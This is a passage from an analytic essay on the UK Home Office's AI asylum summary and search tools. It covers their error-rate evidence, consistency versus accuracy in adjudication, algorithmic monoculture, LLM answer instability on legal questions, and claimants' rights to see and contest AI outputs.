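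Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries. The objection is weaker than it sounds because the precision of a random sample depends on the number of summaries in it and hardly at all on their share of the total. The percentage is also unreliable, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The estimate of 70,000 comes from multiplying the average number of cases it handles in a month by four. That looks too high, since the tool went live on 27 April and the whole queue for a first decision had already fallen below 50,000 the previous November.

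It is only partly clear what counts as a failure. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* notes that the campaigners could not establish the exact test. According to a Home Office answer from September 2026, since quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for "consistency", meaning factual consistency with the interview. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make a summary fail. A summary that omitted the second police visit could therefore pass. A strict specialist might still judge it useless for orientation when a lenient one might not, which could partly explain the disagreement between the two reviews.

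A higher share of summaries failed in the live checks than in the pilot, where 9 per cent failed, but this may not mean that the tool got worse, because the two checks applied different tests. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary, while the live test has no such rule but does include a judgment of usefulness. The pilot also covered two offices, and the Home Office may have changed the tool or its instructions in between. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 9 to 22 per cent, but the rise from 9 to 15 is about as large as its margin of error, assuming that specialists in the pilot checked roughly as many summaries as caseworkers logged. The figures give no evidence that the problem found in the pilot had gone away by the time of the rollout.

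Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox. It received seven reports in four months, while specialists found 45 failures in 203 summaries. Busy people often don't report the faults they notice, which may explain most of the difference. The difference is also consistent with many caseworkers not noticing the faults. Either way, the Home Office can't use these reports to estimate how often the tool goes wrong.

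### The search tool since its rollout

Less is known about the search tool, although caseworkers have had it for longer. The evidence of its accuracy in the pilot comes mostly from users' opinions. Of the 39 who answered the survey, 79 per cent were confident that its answers reflected the country notes, and users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of their questions. Users could check the references it gave but had no way of seeing relevant passages it had missed. The tool apparently saved them 37 minutes a case, but only 54 per cent said they would keep using it, and some saw no advantage over searching the notes themselves.

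ICIBI inspected asylum casework between June and December 2025, before most caseworkers had the summary tool. It found that the search tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied", but gave no error rate. In its survey, which closed in August 2025, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used the search tool. ICIBI also asked whether the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 72 agreed, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral. These answers are weak evidence about the search tool because they cover every AI tool, and because 138 people answered although only 110 said they had used any AI tool.

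The inspectors also found that caseworkers had misused general chatbots, including Copilot and ChatGPT, in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of relying on an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child. Nobody has reported which software, if any, produced the document.

In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing the search tool with the department's country policy team. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that this testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network. The search tool has no equivalent of the 203 checked summaries. The Home Office logs every question caseworkers ask, according to Norris, so it could still test the tool on those questions.

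### What the Home Office and its critics reply

Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) summarises an October 2026 WIRED article on the tools. The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy, and that it monitors performance regularly. It has promised to publish updated evaluations. Norris had earlier told Parliament that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods used in the pilots. That review gives some assurance about the methods, but the samples were still small. The department has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage. But caseworkers across the country already use them on real claims, so the early stage is more a reason for an audit than against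 one.

The inspectorate has not committed to inspecting the tools. A campaigner at Open Rights Group told WIRED that the inspectorate had asked the group for more information while choosing its topics for next year. The inspectorate said it was aware of concerns about the tools but could not confirm what it was considering.

Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. Its evidence still deserves attention because most of it comes from the government itself: answers to eleven parliamentary questions, two ministers' letters and responses to freedom of information requests. Its conclusions need more care. For example, it states that the summaries have no quality assurance, but also states, in the same list, that specialists checked some of them.

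It also doubts that the tools save time overall. By its analysis, the Home Office made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29 per cent. These figures show that faster reading hasn't produced faster decisions across the system, but not that the tools slowed anything down. The number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026, so fewer claims were left to decide, and those may have been harder. The department also loses staff quickly, about 42 per cent a year when the inspectors looked.

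### An evaluation that would answer the open questions

The Home Office's own researchers recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely at first, and then carrying out a full evaluation, much of which would be routine.

Estimating the error rate requires a random sample of live summaries. About 700 would give a margin of error of 3 percentage points if the failure rate is near 20 per cent. Two specialists would check each summary separately, and the Home Office would report how often they disagreed and how often a critical fact was missing. For the search tool, specialists would draw questions at random from the log and find the answers themselves in the country notes before looking at the tool's output.

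The Home Office should also run the same transcript through the summary tool many times. Illingworth did something similar from outside the department. He reconstructed the unpublished prompt, sat a mock interview and ran the prompt a hundred times to see how the summary changed. A reconstructed prompt can't show how much the Home Office's own summaries vary, but the department could repeat the test with the real prompt in an afternoon. If the second police visit appeared in only 80 of 100 summaries, the department would know that claimants like Mariam depend partly on luck for what their summaries include.

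Measuring the effect on decisions would require a randomised trial with blind grading. If 7 per cent of decisions are probably wrong without the tool, the trial would need about 1,350 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 10 per cent. That is a large number, but Calibre reviewers already grade about 3,000 decisions a year in routine sampling. The Home Office would also have to record any other AI that caseworkers used, because some in the comparison group might use tools such as ChatGPT. In the inspectors' survey, 15 per cent of respondents had used tools other than the official two.

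None of this would show whether caseworkers catch a bad summary. To test that, the Home Office needs to plant errors in practice files and give them to caseworkers who are working to their normal targets. ICIBI found that 84 per cent of surveyed caseworkers thought senior managers put quantity first, so a test with unlimited time would overstate how well caseworkers catch the tool's errors in their normal work.

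All of these tests would have to be repeated whenever the model changes, which may be soon. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If that includes the version the Home Office uses, caseworkers will be reading summaries from a model that neither the pilots nor the 203 live checks covered. Before it switches, the department could run the old and new models on the same transcripts and keep the old summaries for comparison.

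## Consistency and accuracy as separate goals

If the Home Office's tool left the second police visit out of every summary, it would treat claimants like Mariam consistently but badly. An authority can measure agreement far more easily than accuracy, so it may be tempted to treat any rise in agreement as an improvement in its decisions.

### Why consistency matters

In 1940 the US attorney general, Robert Jackson, told Congress that it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend largely on which judge happened to hear the case. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues quote the remark because it fits asylum. People can recognize this unfairness without knowing which decision is correct.

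Consistency also makes the law predictable. A lawyer who knows how the courts treat strike organisers can tell Mariam what evidence to collect and whether an appeal is worth the money. *“Noise” and Decision-Making*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, connects this to the British judge Lord Bingham's view that the rule of law requires law to be, as far as possible, "intelligible, clear and predictable".

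The argument from equality can favour repeating a mistake, though. Suppose a judge wrongly refused another strike organiser last month. Refusing Mariam as well would treat the two women alike, but it would add a second mistake without correcting the first. Peters argues in *Foolish Consistency* that equality does not justify consistency in adjudication. The objection is persuasive for claims that have one right answer, but much less so for claims that the law leaves open, where two applicants with the same evidence can reasonably expect the same treatment.

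### Bias, noise and yes-or-no decisions

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, offers a different argument, that making judgments more consistent also makes them more accurate. Bias is the average error in a set of judgments. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. If error means the distance from the true value, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

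Suppose Mariam's true risk of persecution is 30 per cent, and three adjudicators estimate it at 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Their errors are −20, −10 and 0 points, so the mean squared error is (400 + 100 + 0)/3, or about 167. Their average estimate is 20, so the bias is −10 and its square is 100. The estimates differ from their own average by −10, 0 and 10, and the mean of the squared differences is about 67, which added to the squared bias gives the mean squared error of about 167.

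If the three had all said 20, the noise would have disappeared and the mean squared error would have fallen by 67, to 100. The fall would have been the same whatever Mariam's true risk was. This makes the identity attractive where nobody knows the right answer, because an organisation can apparently reduce error just by reducing scatter.

But the calculation holds only if the average stays the same. If all three had settled on 10 per cent, the noise would also have disappeared, but the mean squared error would have risen to 400. Without knowing the true value, nobody can tell whether a change in the average was an improvement. Kahneman described a related difficulty in an interview that Slaw quotes. He said medicine has a lot of noise but also "an objective criterion of truth", and contrasted it with the judicial system.

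The argument runs into further trouble when the output is a decision instead of an estimate. Count a grant as 1 and a refusal as 0, and suppose that Mariam should get asylum and that a share *p* of judges would grant it. The bias is *p* − 1 and the squared noise is *p*(1 − *p*). Then

(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

which is simply the share of judges who get her case wrong. If *p* is 0.6, bias contributes 0.16 and noise 0.24, and 40 per cent of judges are wrong.

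The identity still holds, but the advice to remove the noise and keep the average no longer makes sense, because a judge must either grant or refuse asylum. The judges can agree only if they all grant the claim, which reduces the error to zero, or all refuse it, which raises the error to 100 per cent. If *p* is 0.4 and every judge follows the majority in refusing, the noise disappears but the error rate rises from 60 to 100 per cent, as it did when a model learned a mistake that most adjudicators shared.

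Squaring the errors also gives a wrongful grant and a wrongful refusal the same weight. Refugee law arguably treats wrongful refusals as worse, since its low standard of proof allows some mistaken grants in order to avoid mistaken refusals.

### Agreement in a court that denies nearly everyone

The US immigration courts now produce very uniform results. According to TRAC, judges denied 94.1 per cent of asylum claims in June 2026 and granted 5.5 per cent, and the other 0.4 per cent of applicants received some other form of protection. There were 771 grants in more than 14,000 decisions. The grant rate had been over 50 per cent earlier in President Biden's term and 32 per cent at the end of it.

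During fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to about 38 per cent of the 735 in post when that period began. Under Biden, an average of 5 per cent left each year. The government has since hired 192 permanent judges and 53 temporary ones. Only 43 per cent of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026 had served before President Trump returned to office.

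New judges don't account for the whole fall. TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the six years to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points.

A fall in the grant rate this large forces judges to agree more often, whether or not they decide any better. Suppose a share *p* of judges would grant a particular claim. Two judges picked at random would disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over all claims, this is greatest when *p* is the same for every claim, and *p* must then equal the overall grant rate, *g*. So with many judges, inconsistency can't exceed 2*g*(1 − *g*):

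| Average grant rate | Highest possible inconsistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 32% | 44% |
| 5.5% | 10% |

Actual inconsistency is usually below the ceiling. If judges split evenly over 11 per cent of claims and unanimously refused the rest, their grant rate would still be 5.5 per cent, but two judges chosen at random would disagree on only 5.5 per cent of claims. Limits that use each judge's own grant rate, as Fischman's do, are generally tighter. The simple ceiling is useful because anyone can calculate it from one published number, the overall grant rate. It is the same for a court that grants 94.5 per cent of claims as for one that grants 5.5 per cent.

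The ceiling on disagreement doesn't measure how often judges are wrong. Suppose that 32 per cent of the claims now before the courts should succeed. At a grant rate of 5.5 per cent, judges must wrongly refuse at least 26.5 per cent of all claims, even though two of them would disagree on no more than about one claim in ten. If only 5.5 per cent should succeed, a court that granted 32 per cent of the same claims would wrongly grant at least 26.5 per cent of them. The grant rates alone can't show how much of the change was a correction.

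Much of the agreement could also be due to chance, as in Los Angeles. Two judges who each granted 5.5 per cent of claims by drawing lots would agree on about 90 per cent of claims, but each would refuse 94.5 per cent of the claims the other granted.

Something similar happened at the Board of Immigration Appeals in 2002. Attorney General John Ashcroft removed five members appointed by the previous administration, and new rules let single members decide most appeals, often without a written explanation. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the share of asylum appeals decided in the applicant's favour fell from 37 per cent in fiscal year 2001 to 13 per cent a year later, and 11 per cent by 2005. On those figures, the ceiling on inconsistency dropped from 47 to 20 per cent. They admit they can't know which rate was more just. But because the fall was sudden and coincided with the removals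 and with less scrutiny of each case, they suspected that the Board was no longer an effective check on judges.

### When everyone relies on the same aid

A shared decision aid can also make adjudicators agree more while removing some of the protection applicants get when judges outvote a colleague's mistake. Suppose three judges decide claims by majority vote, each is wrong in 25 per cent of claims, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two judges are, which happens in 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 15.6 per cent, of claims. Now suppose all three follow one aid that is wrong in 25 per cent of claims. Each judge is as accurate as before, and any two now agree every time, up from 62.5 per cent of the time, but the majority is wrong in 25 per cent of claims.

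Most asylum claims go to one adjudicator after another rather than to a panel, and there the effect can be larger. Suppose Mariam deserves asylum and gets three chances, from an officer, a judge and an appeal body, each of which would wrongly refuse her a quarter of the time. If their mistakes are independent, she loses all three times in only 1.6 per cent of cases. If all three rely on the same summary, and it leads them all to wrongly refuse her a quarter of the time, she loses all three times in 25 per cent of cases. If each adjudicator follows the summary half of the time and otherwise decides independently, the chance of three wrongful refusals is about 6 per cent. That is four times what it was without the summary, although no adjudicator has become less accurate.

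An accurate enough aid would still be worth sharing. If it were wrong about only 10 per cent of claims, judges who followed it would do better than the independent panel of three. But an authority can make that comparison only if it knows the error rates, which it doesn't for asylum decisions.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm throughout a field "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that all grow the same crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the main findings. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because the organisations fail in the same cases. Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of "outcome homogenization", the extent to which different systems reject the same people, especially systems that share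 pretrained components. Peng and Garg found that in matching markets, such as hiring, monoculture can help applicants find suitable places but makes results more variable for those at high risk.

Buying aids from several suppliers may therefore not produce independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much different models' mistakes overlap, and simulates a labour market in which firms screen applicants with the same model or with different ones.

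*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds less cause for concern. It casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes systematic exclusion more likely. It also argues that a single algorithm may reduce applicants' control over their own prospects by making it harder to work towards a better result, but may also give them too much control by making the system too easy to game. Both could happen in asylum. Mariam could do little about a fault that affected her case from interview to appeal, and a dishonest preparer who discovered which phrases the summary tool always kept could sell that knowledge to every client.

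Monoculture has an advantage in asylum too, because someone who finds a fault in a shared aid can correct it for everyone at once. Nobody can do that with a mistaken belief that several hundred judges hold to different degrees. But this helps only if the authority looks for faults, and consistent mistakes are harder to notice because no colleague's decision contradicts them.

### Whether language models give the same answer twice

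An aid bought to make decisions more uniform should at least give the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 questions drawn from US federal appeals in which one of the three judges had dissented. An OpenAI model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The researchers then asked three leading models of 2024 which side should win, repeating each question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero.

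The models still gave different answers to the same question. Claude 3.5 did so at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. Outsiders can't be sure of the cause because the companies don't publish enough about their systems. One possible cause is that servers do the calculations in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding.

These percentages make the models look less stable than they were. A model counted as unstable on a question even if it chose one side 19 times and the other side once, though two of those answers picked at random would differ only 10 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of these near-unanimous questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had also deliberately chosen hard cases. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The answers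 in each pair just gave the arguments different weight, as the judges presumably had.

The models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 per cent of answers, but with the courts on only 46 to 54 per cent. Similar training may explain this. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also suggest that the five-paragraph summaries may have favoured one side in each question, whereas the real judges had the full record. If so, models from three companies repeated errors in the summaries they shared, just as an officer and a judge might if they both relied on the same summary of Mariam's interview.

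Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare pairs of chatbot answers, a task with no legal content, and ran each of 50 comparisons ten times with identical inputs. The verdict was the same every time on 40 of the 50. On the other ten, two runs picked at random disagreed about a third of the time. Yet the same chatbot came out ahead overall in all ten runs. As with the Dane County risk score, the stable overall result hid changes in individual cases.

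Repeating a question word for word is also a fairly easy test. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) distinguishes stability under repetition from stability under rewording, and finds that a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested rewording on a legal task. For 138 invented insurance disputes, they asked 15 models whether ordinary English speakers would think the policy covered the loss, phrasing the question in nine ways. Some of the changes were trivial, such as asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no".

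Slight changes in format could lead the models to very different conclusions, and their answers were at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 Americans who had considered the same disputes. Most of the models were older and had openly available weights, so the results may not apply to the best current systems. Purushothama and colleagues also point out that someone with an interest in the outcome could exploit this sensitivity to format. An official who wanted to refuse Mariam asylum could keep rephrasing a question about her credibility until the model gave the answer they wanted, and the file might show only the last attempt.

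Other experiments have found models far more consistent than people. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the legal scholar Eric Posner described giving judges and AI models a problem about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges reached different results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and no errors. In another experiment, about a war crimes case, the defendant's sympathetic or unsympathetic character slightly influenced the judges but not the models.

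This doesn't contradict Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results, because the two tests used different kinds of question. Posner's choice-of-law problem could be answered by applying rules, while judges had split on the 500 appeals. An asylum claim can contain both kinds of question. Dates usually settle whether Mariam filed within a year of arriving, so a good model should get that right every time. But deciding whether her story is believable takes judgment, and a model may change its answer from one run to the next or, worse, give the same answer every time for no good reason.

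Posner suspects that the models' consistency may be a weakness. Law students also apply rules rigidly in such experiments, and Posner asked whether anyone would want them as judges. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related concern about judges who ask a chatbot what a legal term means. These judges assume that the term has one correct meaning and that the model can supply it. Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption, but if the first were false, even a perfectly stable answer would be misleading. If an aid always called Mariam's claim weak, the judge would not learn from it that half of their colleagues would grant the claim.

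Agreement between several current models doesn't show that they are right either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three models grade AI-written reasoning about European human rights cases. The models all ranked the test conditions in the same order, but their grades were closer to each other's than to the human graders'. GPT-5.5 came closest to the human ranking, with a correlation of only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. The quality of the reasoning also barely predicted whether the answer matched the court's decision, so a court wouldn't necessarily adopt a well-argued recommendation.

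### The cost of making adjudicators agree

Many people who find the disparities in asylum decisions shocking still oppose the obvious remedies. In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, Legomsky asks whether the US asylum system could become substantially more consistent without unacceptable drawbacks. According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008), Legomsky concludes that people must sometimes "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse". Legomsky feared that politicians would respond to the disparities by firing adjudicators whom officials considered outliers, which would damage adjudicators' remaining independence.

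The departures of 2025 and 2026 make that fear look reasonable. A judge who has seen so many colleagues leave can work out which decisions are safer without being told. However, TRAC's figures combine dismissals with resignations, and they don't show that the government selected judges by their grant rates.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also reject strict controls, even though they did much to publicise the disparities. They object to a quota that would make every officer grant, say, 35 to 40 per cent of claims, because nobody knows the right percentage and an office's average could be too high or too low. A quota would also be slow to reflect changing conditions abroad, and many countries produce too few claims for a reliable average. They don't expect more detailed legal rules to help much either. They know of no evidence that disagreements about the law cause the disparities, which may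 instead arise because judges differ in how readily they believe people.

They prefer measures that improve how adjudicators reason, such as careful hiring, better training, and lawyers for applicants who can't afford them. They also suggest that the most and least generous judges in a court hear some cases together and find out why they disagree. This would at least show whether the disagreement came from different beliefs about a country or from different attitudes to missing documents. *Noise* suggests assessing each part of a case separately, so that an early impression of one part doesn't affect the rest. This would suit a judge sitting alone, and according to Slaw, tribunals could adopt it. In Mariam's case, a judge would first decide whether the police detained her, and then consider why she stayed for two months afterwards.

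In the late 1990s, Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board monitored differences in grant rates between its regional offices. When the rates for one nationality differed by more than 30 percentage points between two offices, the Board checked whether its information about the country was current and encouraged adjudicators to discuss the difference. A Board official told Ramji-Nogales and colleagues that the number of nationalities with large regional gaps fell from over ten to one or two. This result is promising, but it comes from the Board itself and concerns offices, not individual adjudicators. Rehaag still found very large gaps between the Board's individual adjudicators in 2006.

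The US disability benefits system shows how an effort to reduce inconsistency can turn into pressure to decide cases in one direction. *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* (Taylor 2008) compares this system with asylum. In both, adjudicators must give a yes-or-no answer to claims that lie along a continuum, and so much depends on credibility that nobody may ever know whether a decision was accurate. State examiners approved about 40 per cent of disability claims, and federal judges then granted benefits in well over half of the refusals that claimants brought to them. Congress was worried by this and by differences between judges, and in 1980 it told the Social Security Administration to review more of the judges' decisions.

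The agency began with the judges who approved the most claims. It screened all decisions by those who approved more than 70 per cent, and at first the reviewers looked only at approvals. A judge could escape this attention by refusing more people, whether or not they were disabled. The agency focused on approvals because its studies suggested that judges with high approval rates made more errors, and because claimants already appealed many refusals. The judges sued. By the time a court ruled in 1984, the agency had stopped targeting individual judges, so the court let the programme continue. But the court found that the focus on approval rates had created "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". Taylor regards lasting distrust between the judges and their agency as perhaps the most significant result.

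The best defence of firm rules also comes from disability benefits. Since 1978, the agency has used a table known as the grid to decide many claims. The judge assesses how much physical work the claimant can still do, along with their age, education and work experience, and the grid then determines whether they count as disabled. Before that, the agency relied on vocational experts to say in each case whether suitable jobs existed, and similar claimants could get different answers. The Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). It reasoned that the availability of jobs in the national economy is a general question, which an agency can settle once for everyone, while each claimant still gets a hearing on their own abilities.

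Rules like these can treat nearly identical people differently. If someone can do only sedentary work, has a limited education and has held only unskilled jobs, the grid generally classes them as disabled at 50 but not at 49, although their ability to work doesn't change on their fiftieth birthday. But the rules also let claimants know the cutoff in advance, and they require two judges who agree on the facts to reach the same result.

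An asylum authority could divide its questions in the same way. It makes little sense for hundreds of judges to decide separately whether the police in Mariam's country persecute strike organisers. A rule could settle that general question, as long as someone revised the rule when conditions changed. But judges would still have to decide whether the police detained Mariam herself, and a rule wouldn't stop them from disagreeing about whom to believe.

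Canada's refugee board partly did this with its jurisprudential guides, which were decisions that its chairperson chose as models for later cases. The guides challenged in court concerned claimants from China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The Board told its adjudicators to apply a guide in cases with similar facts or explain why they hadn't. Administrative Law Matters' *Consistency in Administrative Adjudication* describes the Federal Court's 2019 ruling against this policy. The court had no evidence that anyone was punished for departing from a guide, but thought that some adjudicators would feel pressured to adopt its findings of fact. It would have allowed the chairperson to encourage the use of guides if adjudicators clearly remained free to reach their own conclusions. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in 2020.

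The reversal fits the view in Administrative Law Matters that the policy was not especially objectionable. On this view, adjudicators in one tribunal may differ, but they should explain any departure from an earlier decision. This rule seems a sensible compromise for aids that find similar cases. If the software showed a judge that colleagues had granted nine of ten claims like Mariam's, the judge could still refuse hers but would have to say what made it different. A busy judge might go along with the nine to avoid writing the explanation. To keep the rule from favouring one result, an authority could require the same explanation for an unusual grant as for an unusual refusal.

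In a 2019 case about accident benefits, Ontario's Court of Appeal considered a different arrangement. An executive chair had reviewed an adjudicator's draft decision without being asked, and the tribunal had no written policy that let adjudicators decline such reviews. The chair could not order anyone to change a decision, but did recommend which adjudicators should be reappointed. The court held that this was unlawful because adjudicators could reasonably appear to be under compulsion. Voluntary review by colleagues would probably have been lawful. An authority could create the same problem with a decision aid if it logged every time a judge departed from the aid's output and let the people who renew judges' contracts see the log.

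## Who can see, correct and challenge an AI output

If an AI summary leaves out the second police visit to Mariam's mother, Mariam is the person most likely to notice. Contestability means that someone in her position can, in practice, find out that the caseworker had an AI aid, see what it produced, get mistakes corrected, receive reasons that show whether the output affected the decision, and reach a reviewer who can change the result. Asylum systems generally provide such a reviewer, but few reliably provide the rest.

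### Finding out about the aid

The Home Office does not tell claimants that software has summarised their interviews. Its stated reason is that the summary is an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript, according to a freedom of information reply quoted in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that the department releases no "process and/or tooling details" to claimants, and that AI had not changed this. Open Rights Group found the same practice in October.

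The department has a point, since caseworkers don't tell claimants about the notes they take on interviews either. But a caseworker's notes affect only that caseworker's files, while a fault in the summary tool can recur in thousands of files. Caseworkers also know what they left out of their own notes, but not what the tool left out of a summary.

Claimants can't look the tools up in the government's public register of algorithms either. When the legal opinion appeared, the only Home Office entry was a tool that sorts visitor visa applications by likely complexity. When asked whether it would add the asylum tools, the department refused to answer because that request, along with others, would take too much work.

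The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 doesn't fill this gap. It gives people the right to information about significant decisions a computer makes about them, and the right to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights apply only if no human has "meaningful" involvement in the decision. A caseworker decides every asylum claim, so the Home Office can argue that its aids fall outside the rules. Mariam could reply that a caseworker who read only the summary was not meaningfully involved, but to show this she would need to know how the caseworker had worked. The Act also lets ministers use regulations to define meaningful involvement.

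The EU's AI Act goes much further on paper. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is. An authority that uses such a system to make or assist decisions must inform the people concerned. It must also appoint competent staff to oversee the system. The system's design must let these staff override its output and help them stay alert to automation bias. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

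The Act has an exemption much like the one DHS used for tools that only support a decision. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it performs only a "preparatory task" and poses no significant risk. The better view is that a tool that summarises interviews should not qualify, because a summary can materially influence the result, but a supplier could argue that summarising is preparatory. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so it would probably not help a supplier whose tool predicts whether a claim will succeed. But suppliers make the first assessment of whether their own systems are exempt, and the public can't see the part of the EU database that lists high-risk asylum systems.

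In the US immigration courts, no general rule requires anyone to disclose the use of AI. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in EOIR Proceedings* (Owen, 2025), a memo issued in August 2025, mostly concerns what lawyers file. It lets judges adopt orders that make lawyers disclose their AI use, but gives lawyers no way to make judges disclose theirs. In a footnote, Owen warns judges that improper use may lead to discipline, and mentions two federal judges who withdrew rulings after lawyers questioned their accuracy. The lawyers could find those errors because they appeared in the rulings, but an AI summary that a judge reads in private leaves no such trace. Owen also states that the memo creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

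Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. Departments must assess a system's likely impact and publish the results. They must also give notice that automation will be used in a decision and explain the decision afterwards, with stricter duties for systems with greater impact. These rules are clearer than anything a claimant gets in Britain. But the Directive is government policy, not a statute, so a person who wasn't notified can't count on a court to cancel the decision for that reason.

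### Seeing the output and correcting it

Illingworth points out that British claimants may correct the record of their interview but may not see the AI summary of it. Suppose the transcript correctly records eleven days in detention and the summary gives nine. The claimant could check the transcript, find no error, and never learn that the caseworker had read "nine".

The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson say in an opinion for Open Rights Group that this is probably unlawful. They argue that a mistake could have such grave consequences that fairness entitles claimants to know about the AI and how the Home Office uses it, and to receive the summary. They also rely on data protection law. A summary of Mariam's interview contains personal data about her politics, so the Home Office must keep it accurate, explain what it does with the data, give her a copy if she asks and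 correct any errors. Officials may withhold data if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the barristers can't foresee how that exemption would apply here.

These arguments are the strongest in the opinion because they hold no matter how carefully caseworkers read the evidence. The barristers also argue that a caseworker who relies on a summary may fail to consider relevant evidence, which would make the decision irrational in law. They accept that this problem disappears if the caseworker properly considers the whole file, but they had found no clear guidance that required this. Two months later, Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence, so the argument now depends on whether they do.

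No court has ruled on the opinion, and the government has not really answered its main point. When an MP asked what process existed for addressing errors, Norris referred to existing quality control and to feedback mechanisms. These are internal, and a claimant can't trigger any of them.

The Home Office could send Mariam the summary with the transcript and give her time to comment before the caseworker decides. She might need an interpreter, and she could correct a wrong number more easily than a remark that she was vague about dates. The barristers suggest replacing the summary with an index that lists, for example, the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. An index can also miss relevant paragraphs, but a caseworker would have to open the transcript to use it.

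The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt that instructs the summary tool, citing cyber security and possible abuse. The barristers doubt that publishing it would create these risks. Even if they are wrong, the risks of publishing the prompt are not a reason to withhold Mariam's summary from her.

In the US, what applicants see of an AI output depends largely on whether the government uses it as evidence. In *Matter of R-K-K-* (2015), the Board of Immigration Appeals let judges doubt an applicant whose account closely resembles someone else's. The judge must first point out the similarities, give the applicant a reasonable chance to explain them, and consider all the circumstances. If a government lawyer produced forty narratives like hers in court, Mariam could answer that one translator had worked on all the forms.

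An applicant might never hear about a similarity flag that only made an asylum officer suspicious. In *Abtew v. Department of Homeland Security* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the government to withhold an officer's memo explaining a proposed referral, because the memo was part of the agency's internal deliberations. The government could well make the same argument about a flag that shaped such a memo.

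Canada's Federal Court was less willing to accept secrecy in *Barre v. Canada* (2022). Officials wanted to strip two women of refugee status because their photographs seemed to match those of Kenyan students. The women suspected that facial recognition software had produced the matches, but the government would not reveal its method, and the refugee tribunal allowed this. The court set aside the tribunal's decision as unfair. The women at least knew there was a match to dispute, which Mariam would not.

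### Reasons that show the aid's influence

If a summary leads a caseworker to overlook the second police visit, the refusal letter won't mention it. Mariam can point out the omission on appeal without knowing its cause, but the Home Office will not learn from her appeal that its tool was at fault.

The EU Court of Justice has considered a similar problem in credit scoring. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people special rights over decisions that a computer makes alone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer might have received no explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and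 the agency denied having decided anything.

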